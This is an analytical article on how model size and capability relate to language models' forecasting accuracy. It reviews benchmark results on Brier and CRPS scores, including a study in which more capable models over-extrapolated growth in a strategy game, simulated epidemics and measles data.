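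The same test included two models from Mistral AI, a 7B model and a larger one called 8x7B, which combines eight sets of parameters. Their scores were almost the same. The 7B model scored 0.237 and the 8x7B model scored 0.238 when they answered directly, and they scored 0.243 and 0.238 when they reasoned first.

Newer small models can be just as weak. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), the 8B version of Llama 3.1 also scored worse than 0.25 when asked for only a probability, and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

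### The mixed results from FOReCAst

The widest range of small open models appears in FOReCAst, a benchmark of resolved Metaculus questions that is unrelated to ForecastBench. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared smaller and larger models from five families on the same questions. The larger model did worse in two families. What they call the Brier score rose from 0.37 for GPT-2 to 0.42 for GPT-2 XL, and from 0.75 for OLMo 1B to 0.83 for OLMo 7B. The other three families improved with size. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.45 between the smallest and largest Pythia models, from 0.41 to 0.30 for BLOOM, and from 0.32 to 0.25 for Qwen2.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that size alone does not reliably predict forecasting performance.

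Their numbers are weak evidence about size, partly because this "Brier score" is not the usual one. It compares the model's confidence with a target based on the human crowd's forecast, instead of with the outcome. If the crowd gave the correct answer a probability of P, the target is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P).

A crowd at 50% gives a target of 0.5, and a crowd that was certain and right gives a target of only 0.73. A model that was also certain and right would be penalized for being too confident, with a score of (1 − 0.73)² ≈ 0.07. Worse, the published formula doesn't depend on whether the model chose the right answer, so taken literally, it gives a perfect score to a model that is 73% confident of something false if the crowd was certain of the truth.

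The published scores don't seem to fit this formula either. When the crowd is certain and right, the worst possible score is 0.73² ≈ 0.53. OLMo 7B could average 0.83 only if the crowd had given very low probabilities to the correct answer on most questions, which is unlikely for forecasts made just before the questions resolved. Yuan and colleagues may have calculated the score differently than they describe.

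The confidence figures are also doubtful because they measure how predictable each answer's text was to the model, which may differ from how likely the forecast is to be right. Yuan and colleagues calculated them from the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, converted to a number between 0 and 1, rather than from probabilities stated by the models. Llama 3.1 8B often produced long strings of zeros instead of answering yes or no, yet its confidence score was 0.99.

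The method of combining ten sampled answers affected the score more than any increase in size within a family. For an early Llama model with 7 billion parameters, switching from the most confident answer to a weighted average improved the score from 0.52 to 0.29, while accuracy barely changed. Post-training had an even larger effect. On the shared questions, OLMo 7B scored 0.36 when trained to follow instructions, compared with 0.83 without that training.

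The shared set has only 145 yes/no questions, and Yuan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But both cases of inverse scaling persist when each family is tested on every question after its own cutoff. On 401 questions, GPT-2 XL still scored worse than GPT-2, though the gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.03. On the shared set, GPT-2 XL was more accurate than GPT-2, at 71% against 59%. Overconfidence would produce this combination of higher accuracy and a worse score, but this score and these confidence figures aren't enough to conclude that it did.

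The improvements in FOReCAst are no more reliable. Qwen2.5 7B had the best score on the shared questions and an accuracy of 68%, but its F1 was 0.08. F1 is low when a model misses most of the events that happen or wrongly predicts many that don't. Under the usual definition of F1, this accuracy and F1 imply about two correct Yes answers in 145 questions. The model apparently answered No almost every time, which scores well when most questions resolve No.

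### All the pairs together

The table below lists these pairs and the Llama 3.1 pair from *Change My View?*, which predicted the outcomes of online debates. For families with three sizes, it compares the smallest with the largest. A negative change means the larger model did better.

| Smaller → larger model | Questions and information | Smaller | Larger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | Metaculus, with news | 0.274 | 0.188 | −0.086 |
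| Qwen2.5 7B → 32B | Polymarket, question only | 0.234 | 0.210 | −0.024 |
| Qwen3 32B → 235B | Metaculus, with news | 0.207 | 0.192 | −0.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Pro | Generated questions, with research | 0.179 | 0.165 | −0.014 |
| GPT-5 Mini → GPT-5 | Generated questions, with research | 0.155 | 0.149 | −0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.1 | Polymarket, question only | 0.186 | 0.183 | −0.003 |
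| Claude Sonnet 4.6 → Opus 4.6 | Polymarket, question only | 0.189 | 0.192 | +0.004 |
| Mistral 7B → 8x7B | Direct answer | 0.237 | 0.238 | +0.001 |
| Mistral 7B → 8x7B | Reasoning first | 0.243 | 0.238 | −0.005 |
| Llama 2 7B → 70B | Direct answer | 0.353 | 0.283 | −0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B → 70B | Reasoning first | 0.264 | 0.282 | +0.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | Online debates | 0.282 | 0.312 | +0.030 |
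| GPT-2 → GPT-2 XL | FOReCAst, modified score | 0.37 | 0.42 | +0.05 |
| OLMo 1B → 7B | FOReCAst, modified score | 0.75 | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| Pythia 14M → 2.8B | FOReCAst, modified score | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| BLOOM 560M → 7.1B | FOReCAst, modified score | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 7B | FOReCAst, modified score | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.07 |

Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.001 from the difference between the scores shown. The change for the newer Claude pair covers only questions that both models answered.

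Outside FOReCAst, the larger model did worse by more than 0.004 only in cases that involve a Llama model and scores above 0.25. When both models in a pair scored below 0.25, the larger one was never clearly worse. Larger models therefore seem to forecast worse than smaller ones mainly when the models can't yet forecast the questions they are given.

The benefit of size also seems to shrink as the smaller model improves. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.274 and the larger model in its family scored 0.086 better, while GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155 and its larger counterpart scored only 0.006 better. The pattern is loose because the two comparisons used different questions, and some of it is to be expected because an unusually bad score is easy to beat.

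Li and colleagues' data can't establish their further conclusion that scaling stops helping once models reach the level of the Claude models. The interval for Opus 4.1 against Sonnet 4.5 includes an advantage for Opus of up to 0.011, nearly twice the gain that Bosse and colleagues found for GPT-5 over GPT-5 Mini. Opus could easily have an advantage as large as GPT-5's without the difference being significant in this comparison.

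There is little evidence about the effect of parameter count itself. Among the pairs in which the larger model had a clear advantage on a standard Brier score, only Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 with direct answers have published sizes, and the smaller Llama 2 model did better with the other prompt. All of these models are general-purpose, so the comparisons don't show how a small model trained specifically to forecast would perform.

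### Does the kind of question matter more than size?

Li and colleagues argue that the category of event matters far more than the model's size or version. Their scores do vary a lot between categories. These are the results for the later questions, with the number of questions in each category:

| Category | Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
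| Other | 745 | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.229 | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.203 | 0.192 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.210 | 0.171 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.274 | 0.179 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.149 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
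| Entertainment | 14 | 0.199 | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Finance | 14 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.218 |

Qwen2.5 7B's score ranges from 0.149 on geopolitics to 0.274 on science and technology, a spread about five times the overall gain from moving to the 32B model. But some categories may be easier to forecast than others. Li and colleagues don't report the share of Yes outcomes in each category, so readers can't compare these scores with that of a base-rate forecast.

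Comparing models of the same family within a category avoids this problem. The larger Qwen model did better in all seven categories with more than 14 questions and worse only in the two with 14. The improvement was uneven, since science and technology has about 6% of the questions but accounts for about a quarter of the total improvement.

The decline from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 is uneven across categories too. Opus 4.6 scored worse in all nine, but politics, geopolitics and finance account for about 60% of the decline with only 112 questions between them. In the other six categories combined, it scored only about 0.004 worse. On the 34 geopolitics questions, the score worsened from 0.102 to 0.229. Judging by how much scores vary across the whole set, one model's score on that many questions has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way, so the size of the geopolitics decline is very uncertain.

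In Lu's Metaculus results, Qwen3-235B beat Qwen3-32B in all seven categories, and GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini in six. GPT-4o-mini did better on environment and energy, scoring 0.228 to GPT-4o's 0.295. Several categories are small, with 16 questions on arts and about 30 each on health and sports, so a smaller model could occasionally win one by chance even if the larger model is much better overall.

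## Where have more capable models been found to forecast worse?

More capable models have made worse forecasts when they had to give a range of numbers for something that grows faster and faster and then stops growing. Merrill and colleagues found this in a strategy game, simulated epidemics and several sets of historical data. This is the most thoroughly tested case of stronger models forecasting worse than weaker ones, but it isn't direct evidence about yes/no questions because the forecasts were numerical. Their main comparison also ranks models by ECI, a measure of capability, rather than by parameter count.

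### Forecasting a strategy game

Real events can take months or years to resolve, and a model may already have learned the outcomes of past ones. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided both problems by asking models about Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on the Civilization series, in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, discover technologies and fight each other (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim*). It froze 11 games at turn 60, asked models what would happen later, and checked their forecasts against the rest of each game. Since the games were new, no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

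The model's only information about a game is a written report on the world at turn 60. A typical report has about 300 lines and can include maps. It lists each civilization's government, treasury, technologies and cities, shows how these changed every five turns, and ends with a list of events. In one report, a civilization called Komi has 19 cities, and its treasury has grown at an increasing rate from 50 gold to 261, gaining 5 gold in the first five turns and 41 in the last five.

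The questions cover seven horizons, 30 turns apart, from turn 90 to 270. One question asks how many cities Komi will have at turn 240. The model answers with five numbers, called quantiles, such as 12, 18, 24, 30 and 38. This answer would assign a 10% chance to fewer than 12 cities, 25% to fewer than 18, 50% to fewer than 24, 75% to fewer than 30 and 90% to fewer than 38. There are 2,310 such questions about six quantities, and 4,655 yes/no questions, such as whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The numerical forecasts are scored with CRPS, the counterpart of the Brier score for numbers, which keeps rising as a forecast moves further from the outcome.

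At the shortest horizon, more capable models made better numerical forecasts, with a Spearman correlation of +0.67 between ECI and accuracy across 28 models. By the fifth horizon they did worse, with a correlation of −0.36, and at the longest it was −0.42.

Misreading the reports probably doesn't explain this. Lee and colleagues also asked the models about facts already stated in the reports, and the nine models they examined most closely made almost no mistakes. The worst Brier score among the nine was 0.032.

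On the game's yes/no questions, the correlation with ECI was positive at every horizon, ranging from +0.29 to +0.63. But the forecasts were not good. The nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at the shortest horizon to 0.264 at the longest, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. At the longest horizon, the positive correlation therefore partly means that the more capable models' forecasts were less bad.

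People also found the game hard. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 numerical questions, the average of their forecasts had a normalized CRPS of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the available answers. The pilot is too small to show whether people or models are better at the game.

### The quantities that can collapse

Merrill and colleagues suspected that capable models were doing badly on quantities that can grow quickly and then collapse, so they sorted the six quantities by how often each declined in the games. They sorted them using only the games, not the models' forecasts, so they could not have picked the groups to fit the result.

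| Quantity | How it behaved in the games | Correlation at the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases | −0.46 |
| Territory | Declined in 35% to 48% of cases | −0.36 |
| Population | Declined in 35% to 48% of cases | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | Declined in 35% to 48% of cases | −0.10 |
| Overall score | Protected from lasting decline | +0.12 |
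| Number of technologies | Cannot fall | +0.22 |

All four quantities that can collapse have negative correlations, and the other two have positive ones. The pooled correlation for the four is −0.50 (p = 0.007), but only the treasury correlation is statistically significant on its own, and those for population and cities are close to zero.

The overall inversion also depends partly on the treasury and would be much less convincing without it. When Merrill and colleagues left the treasury out, the correlation at the longest horizon shrank from −0.42 to −0.26, which is no longer significant (p = 0.18). At the second-longest horizon, the correlation without the treasury was −0.42 and still significant.

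The models clearly underestimated the risk of treasury collapses. At the last two horizons, about half of the treasuries were below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts.

### Isolating the cause with simulated epidemics

A game has too many moving parts to show which of them causes the inversion. Merrill and colleagues therefore simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The number of new infections each day is

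β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. A fixed share of the infected recover each day. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow by a nearly constant percentage a day. At some point between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cuts the transmission rate by 30% to 70%.

The models received the first 60 days as a plain list of numbers, with no indication that it described an epidemic, and forecast the numbers 30 to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. It was +0.61 when the models forecast series that grew by a steady amount before a similar drop. A sudden drop is therefore not enough to make more capable models do worse, because the growth before it also has to be accelerating.

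One simulated series shows how this can happen. Suppose a population of one million has five infected people on day 20. Each infected person infects 0.2 others a day, and 10% of the infected recover each day, so the number of infected people grows by 10% a day. On day 100, an intervention cuts transmission by 60%. All of these values are within the ranges that Merrill and colleagues used. Without the random noise that they added, the series looks like this:

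| Days after the last observation | New infections that day | Forecast if 10% growth continues | Forecast if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 30 | about 700 | about 720 | 41 |
| 60 | about 500 | about 12,500 | 41 |
| 90 | about 250 | about 218,000 | 41 |
| 210 | about 13 | about 20 billion | 41 |

For a single-number forecast, CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome. At 30 days, the forecaster who spotted the growth is off by about 20 infections, and the one who expected no change is off by about 660. At 90 days, the first is off by more than 200,000 and the second by about 200. Recognizing the growth takes skill and helps until the growth ends, after which a forecaster who never noticed it does better.

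Real models give a range of numbers rather than one, and in the study the more capable ones mostly raised the top of that range. Nothing in the first 60 days shows that an intervention is coming, so it would be unfair to expect any model to predict it. But a good forecaster would know that growth like this can't last and would assign a higher probability to it ending.

Growth sometimes ends before the intervention, which comes on day 70 at the earliest. If every parameter is in the middle of its published range, new infections peak between about day 60 and day 70 because the epidemic is running out of people to infect. These series still rise quickly and then fall, so they test the same weakness. However, some may already have been slowing or falling in the 60 days of data given to the models, which would have provided some warning of the decline.

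The linear series don't perfectly match the epidemics either, because they resume growing along the same trend after their drop, whereas the epidemics die down. To check whether this mattered, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 linear series that dropped to a lower level and stayed there. More capable models again did better, with a correlation of +0.70.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of these correlations. One appendix gives −0.57 for the epidemics and +0.59 for the linear series before one weak model, Qwen2.5 7B, was added. Another appendix gives +0.52 for the linear series, and a third passage describes the linear correlation as null at every horizon. None of these versions shows an inversion on linear growth, so the contrast with the epidemics holds whichever is right.

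A more important gap is that Merrill and colleagues never tested series in which accelerating growth continues. They expected to find no relationship between capability and accuracy there and thought the test would add little. But if growth in the example had continued at 10% a day, the forecaster who extrapolated it would have scored much better at every horizon. Capable models might therefore do much better than weak ones on such series. Whether they forecast fast-growing quantities worse in general would then depend on how often the growth breaks before the forecast comes due.

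### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the real data they tried:

| Data | Sample | Chosen because growth had reversed? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 60 country series | Yes | −0.54 |
| House prices | 19 US metropolitan areas | Yes | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes | Yes | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | 1,339 state-seasons | No | +0.64 |
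| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 state-seasons | No | −0.41 |

The first three rows have the most negative correlations, but they are weaker evidence than the measles results. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because a boom or an outbreak had already turned around, and anyone who extrapolates growth will score badly on such a sample. The same forecaster might score very well on housing markets that kept rising or countries where inflation kept accelerating. The results show that the inversion also occurs outside simulations, but not how often a user would encounter it. Merrill and colleagues also make this point, and they treat the housing and hyperinflation results only as indications of direction because the samples are so small.

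The measles data come much closer to a fair test. They cover 35 seasons in the United States, from 1928 to 1962, before the first measles vaccine. Merrill and colleagues included every state-season (one state's case counts over one season) that had enough data and a peak of more than 50 cases, however severe the outbreak was. Given 12 weeks of counts, the more capable models forecast better at short horizons and worse at long ones, as in the game.

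Even in this sample, nearly every series that starts with rising cases will eventually turn around, because measles outbreaks rise and fall. The measles results show that more capable models can do worse on a natural set of outbreaks that nobody picked for their reversals, but it doesn't follow that they would also do worse on quantities that can keep growing for much longer, such as company revenues or the number of users of a new app.

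More capable models didn't forecast influenza worse. Flu cases also rise and then fall each season, so growth followed by a decline doesn't always make more capable models worse. The paper's abstract lists COVID-19, measles, housing and hyperinflation as successful replications but doesn't mention influenza.

Memorization is unlikely to have caused the inversion. All of these records are public, so a model might have memorized some of the series during training. But that would probably help the more capable models, making them look better at long horizons.

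In the measles forecasts at 16 weeks, three versions of Mistral Large, with ECI scores of 128 or 129, had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, among the best of all the models. OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast each averaged more than 100,000 cases. A few wildly wrong forecasts can produce averages that large. Merrill and colleagues compute the measles correlation from ranks, so a huge average affects it no more than any other last place would. But those few forecasts can still put a model near the bottom, even if its typical forecast is reasonable.

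These three also weren't the three most capable models. DeepSeek-V3 has an ECI of 137, lower than most of the others, and leaving out DeepSeek's models makes the correlation more negative. In the game, too, capability explains only part of the difference between models. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both have an ECI of 147, but of the nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, o3 had the best normalized CRPS (0.283) and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst (0.590).

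### How robust is the inversion?

The 28 models count as fewer than 28 independent pieces of evidence. They come from seven companies, two of the Mistral entries are the same model under different names, and some Grok entries differ only in whether reasoning is switched on. If one company's models were both capable and bad at this task, they alone could produce a negative correlation.

Merrill and colleagues tested this in several ways:

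| Models included | Game, longest horizon | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| All but one company, each left out in turn | −0.35 to −0.53 | −0.20 to −0.53 |
| Most capable model from each of 16 releases | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| Least capable model from each of 16 releases | −0.55 | −0.32 |
| Most capable model from each of 7 companies | −0.54 | −0.86 |

The correlation is negative every time. It was also negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model per release, both in the game and for measles. Duplicate models therefore don't explain the inversion and, if anything, seem to weaken it.

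The measles result is the more fragile of the two. Without the three Mistral entries it falls to −0.20 (p = 0.34), so Mistral's unusually good forecasts account for about half of it. The result is also not statistically significant when only the least capable model from each release is included.

The correlation is stronger when models are compared within the same company. On the four game quantities that can collapse, controlling for company changed it from −0.51 to −0.76. It was −0.80 among OpenAI's ten models (p = 0.008) and −0.82 among Anthropic's five (p = 0.13). The paper wrongly attributes the high Anthropic p-value to a limit on how low it can go with only five models. Another appendix correctly puts that limit at about 0.017, so the Anthropic result is weak evidence.

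Merrill and colleagues argue that comparing models from the same company holds post-training roughly constant. This is hard to believe for OpenAI, whose models in the study range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and include several that it trained to reason at length. Comparing OpenAI's models with each other rules out differences between companies as the cause, but it can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of everything else OpenAI changed between those models.

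All of these correlations are imprecise, so the inversion could be strong or quite weak. A correlation of −0.42 from 28 models has a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to just below zero, by the usual approximation. Merrill and colleagues report an interval from −0.75 to −0.17 for the four quantities that can collapse.

The true uncertainty in the game is probably larger, because Merrill and colleagues' intervals only allow for the choice of models and treat the questions as fixed. The roughly 330 numerical questions at each horizon come from only 11 games, with six quantities for each of about five civilizations per game. Outcomes within a game depend on each other, because when one civilization conquers land, another loses it. A different set of 11 games could therefore give a noticeably different correlation. The simulated epidemics and the measles seasons don't have this problem, which is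 why they matter so much to the case.

### What the result leaves open about size

The study provides little evidence about small models because most of them couldn't do the task. Merrill and colleagues tested three with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. These often explained how they would approach the problem instead of answering, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a readable forecast in 21% to 48% of attempts, depending on the data. Only Qwen2.5 7B was reliable enough to include, and only on some of the data. The negative correlations therefore come from models that are all reasonably capable, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (ECI 114) to Claude Opus 4.6 (ECI 155), and don't show that a very small model would forecast epidemics better than a large one.

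The paper's main result is about capability, but in its one direct test of size, the larger of two versions of Llama 3.1 also made worse forecasts of the simulated epidemics.

The study also leaves out the newest models. By September 2026, Epoch AI had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, 12 points above Claude Opus 4.6. That gap is more than a quarter of the range of scores in the study. Merrill and colleagues point out that many earlier cases of inverse scaling, on other kinds of tasks, reversed once models became even larger. They saw no such reversal among the most capable models they tested, but it could have begun with models released since.

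No outside group seems to have repeated the study by early October 2026. The same three researchers wrote the study and the paper describing the game benchmark, so the paper is not an independent check on the study. *CivWorldBench* (2026) also uses Freeciv and cites the benchmark, but there is no indication that it repeats the comparison between capability and CRPS. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv to study conditional and causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Running GPT-6 Astra on the original 11 games would be much simpler, since their outcomes are already known.

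## Why can the same forecasts look better on yes/no scores and worse on a full distribution?

A yes/no score tests a numerical forecast at a single threshold, such as whether a town will have more than 150 cases of a disease. CRPS tests the forecast at every threshold, including some far above any actual outcome. A model can therefore get better at ordinary thresholds, put a little more probability on implausibly large numbers, and end up with better Brier scores but a worse CRPS.

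Merrill and colleagues found this combination in both the strategy game and the measles data. They attribute it to capable models setting the upper end of their forecasts too high. This explanation fits the game fairly well, but most of the measles forecasts were too low.

### Adding up Brier scores

Write F(z) for the probability that a forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, and y for the actual outcome. Then

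CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 if it was higher. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?" It is also the Brier score for "Will the outcome be above z?", because swapping Yes and No doesn't change the size of the error. The integral adds up these scores over all values of z. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, so a CRPS for measles is a number of cases.

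Suppose two forecasters predict the number of cases in two towns, and each gives the same forecast for both towns. Forecaster A gives a 90% chance to exactly 100 cases and a 10% chance to 200. Forecaster B gives a 70% chance to 100 cases and a 30% chance to 10,000. One town ends up with 180 cases and the other with 100.

On the question "Will there be more than 150 cases?", A gives a probability of 10% and B gives 30%. The answer is Yes in one town and No in the other. A scores 0.81 and 0.01, for an average of 0.41. B scores 0.49 and 0.09, for an average of 0.29, which is better because lower scores are better.

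But B's CRPS is 907 and A's is only 33. The table shows where the difference comes from:

| Thresholds | Width of the range | A's average Brier score | B's average Brier score | Added to A's CRPS | Added to B's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 180 | 80 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 32.8 | 23.2 |
| 180 to 200 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 200 to 10,000 | 9,800 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 882 |

B is never much worse than A at any one threshold. On "Will there be more than 5,000 cases?", A scores 0 and B scores 0.09. But B gets the same 0.09 penalty at every threshold from 200 to 10,000, and this range is more than 100 times as wide as the range where B does better.

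B's Brier score at 150 would be the same whether its 30% were on 250 cases or on a billion, but its CRPS would be very different. With the 30% on 250 cases, B's CRPS would be 29.5, and B would beat A on both scores.

The example doesn't prove that B is a bad forecaster either, because we can't tell from two towns how often an outbreak reaches 10,000 cases. When one does, A's CRPS is 9,881 and B's is 4,851. If that happened in more than about 15% of towns, and the rest were split evenly between 100 and 180 cases, B would have the better average CRPS. Merrill and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because they didn't test series in which fast growth continues.

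How much worse B scores than A also depends on the scale. CRPS gives the step from 9,000 to 9,001 cases as much weight as the step from 100 to 101. If the forecasters predicted the natural logarithm of the number of cases instead, A would score 0.24 and B 0.53. B would still do worse, but its score would be about twice A's rather than 27 times. The log scale is a reasonable alternative for epidemics, where a tenfold error matters more than an error of ten cases, and it would be a useful check on the measles result.

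### The reversal in the models' forecasts

These are the correlations between capability and accuracy on the two kinds of score:

| Forecasts | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Game, separate yes/no and numerical questions, longest horizon | +0.56 | −0.42 |
| Game, both scores from the numerical forecasts, four quantities that can collapse | +0.50 | −0.51 |
| Measles, both scores from the numerical forecasts, 16 weeks ahead | +0.28 to +0.55 | −0.40 |
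| Measles, both scores from the numerical forecasts, 20 weeks ahead | +0.28 to +0.57 | −0.41 |

Merrill and colleagues report a correlation of +0.45 across all horizons for the game's own yes/no questions, close to the 0.48 that Lee and colleagues found with a few more models.

Individual models also ranked differently on the two scores. Among the nine that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score (0.220) and Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst (0.313), but o3 had the best CRPS and Gemini 2.5 Pro the worst.

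The yes/no and numerical results come from different questions. The yes/no questions come from ten templates, some of which ask for comparisons, and the numerical ones come from six. Capable models might just be better at what the yes/no questions ask about.

To rule this out, Merrill and colleagues calculated yes/no forecasts from the numerical ones. For example, the earlier forecast for Komi's cities had a median of 24 and a 75th percentile of 30. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives about a 46% chance of more than 25 cities.

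If the model's 90th percentile had been 380 instead of 38, its forecast would still give a 46% chance of more than 25 cities, so its Brier score would be the same. Its CRPS would be worse by about 11 cities if the outcome was below 30. Between the 75th and 90th percentiles, the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold falls from 25% to 10%, so the Brier score there averages about 0.03. The larger answer makes that range 342 cities wider, and each extra city adds about 0.03 to the CRPS.

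Merrill and colleagues used the median outcome for each quantity and turn as the threshold. On the four quantities that can collapse, capability had a correlation of +0.50 with the resulting Brier scores and −0.51 with CRPS. The type of question therefore can't explain the reversal.

These two figures may not match as closely as they seem to. The paper says the +0.50 covers all horizons, but elsewhere in the same appendix it gives −0.51 for the last two horizons only. The derived Brier correlation was positive at every horizon but statistically significant only from the fourth to the sixth, so at the longest horizon the derived scores are only weak evidence that more capable models do better. Merrill and colleagues also report that, among the 11 models that reasoned by default, the correlation at the longest horizon was only +0.22 for the Brier score, against −0.70 for CRPS.

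The measles questions used nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of all outcomes. At 16 weeks, the Brier correlation was +0.28 at the lowest threshold, +0.55 at the 60th percentile and +0.43 at the 90th. It was significant from the 40th percentile up, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. Some of these questions were probably easy, because the thresholds seem to be the same for every state. For example, a state with few people is unlikely to pass the national median, while a large one often will.

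CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores at every threshold, so a model with a worse CRPS than another must have a worse Brier score at some thresholds. Merrill and colleagues therefore can't be quite right that the reversal comes from the difference between CRPS and single-threshold scores and not from the choice of threshold. In the measles data, the thresholds with worse scores probably lie mostly above the 90th percentile of outcomes, the highest threshold tested. Case counts can't be negative, which leaves little room for large losses below the 10th percentile.

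This argument holds strictly when comparing any two models, but not for correlations, because they don't add up across thresholds in the same way. Still, it is hard to see where else the capable models could have lost so much.

### The upper end of the forecast

Merrill and colleagues also scored each of the five quantiles separately with pinball loss, which penalizes a forecast according to how far it is from the outcome and whether it is too high or too low. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 times the distance if the outcome is higher than the forecast and 0.1 times the distance if it is lower. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by choosing a number that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding.

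More capable models gave better 90th percentiles at short horizons and worse ones at long horizons. On the four game quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and 90th-percentile accuracy went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. For measles, it went from +0.63 at 2 weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. The correlation for the 10th percentile changed much less in both cases.

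More capable models also gave wider ranges. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles correlated with capability at +0.73 in the game and +0.45 for measles. Merrill and colleagues describe this as the upper end rising while the lower end stays fixed.

In the game, the median forecast seems to have risen too. The distance from the median to the 90th percentile correlated with capability at +0.75, and the distance from the 10th percentile to the median correlated at +0.70. If the 10th percentile didn't change, the median must have risen. The difference between the two correlations doesn't show that the upper half widened more, because a rank correlation measures how consistently a distance grows with capability, not by how much. In the measles data, the correlation for the lower distance was only +0.32, which isn't significant, so the paper's description fits better there.

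### Is this overconfidence?

For the most part, "overconfidence" is the wrong word, because capable models gave wider ranges, which usually means less confidence.

In the two-town example, B gives a 30% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and neither town has close to that many. If such outbreaks almost never happen, B should be more confident that the answer is No. The usual remedy for overconfidence, moving forecasts towards 50%, would make B's forecast worse. Moving it to 40%, for example, would worsen its score on the question from 0.09 to 0.16.

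A model that raised its whole forecast would be overconfident in the ordinary sense. If even its 10th percentile were above 5,000, it would give more than a 90% chance to a value above 5,000, which doesn't happen. Some individual forecasts may be like this, but the 10th-percentile results suggest that it isn't the main pattern.

Merrill and colleagues prefer the term "overcommitment", meaning that capable models detect growth and then rely too heavily on it continuing. That term is more accurate, although a model whose 10th percentile remains low still assigns some probability to a collapse.

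The coverage results make "overconfidence" an even less suitable term. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall below a stated quantile, so it should be 90% for the 90th percentile. It was too low on average, but it rose with capability, with a correlation of +0.53 in the game and +0.54 for measles. By this measure, the more capable models were better calibrated at the upper end, even though they did worse on pinball loss there.

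### Most measles forecasts were too low

Averaged over the models, coverage was as follows:

| Outcomes below the stated | Ideal | Game, longest horizon | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| 50th percentile | 50% | 44% | 10% |

According to Merrill and colleagues, outcomes rarely reach the upper end of the forecast. More often, outcomes stay near the median, far below the capable models' 90th percentiles, and the penalties for this dominate the average. They say the mechanism is the same in the game and in the measles data.

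The measles figures don't fit that account. About 79% of outcomes were above the stated 90th percentile, so the common error was to expect too few cases. The 90th percentile was too high only about a fifth of the time, and the penalty is 0.1 per case for overshooting, compared with 0.9 for undershooting. For overshoots to add more to the average model's total penalty than undershoots, the average overshoot would have to be about 34 times as large as the average undershoot. In the game, it would have to be only about six times as large, which is much more plausible for quantities that grow quickly and then collapse.

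Overshoots can be that large because a forecast can be too high by any amount, while even a forecast of zero cases is wrong only by the size of the outbreak. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks. Merrill and colleagues left them out of their main chart but included them in the reported correlation of −0.41.

A single forecast could produce an average like that. Suppose a model gives a sensible 75th percentile for one state-season but a 90th percentile of 4 billion cases. By the same arithmetic as in the Komi example, this adds about 130 million to its CRPS if the outcome is low, which raises its average over 1,339 state-seasons by nearly 100,000.

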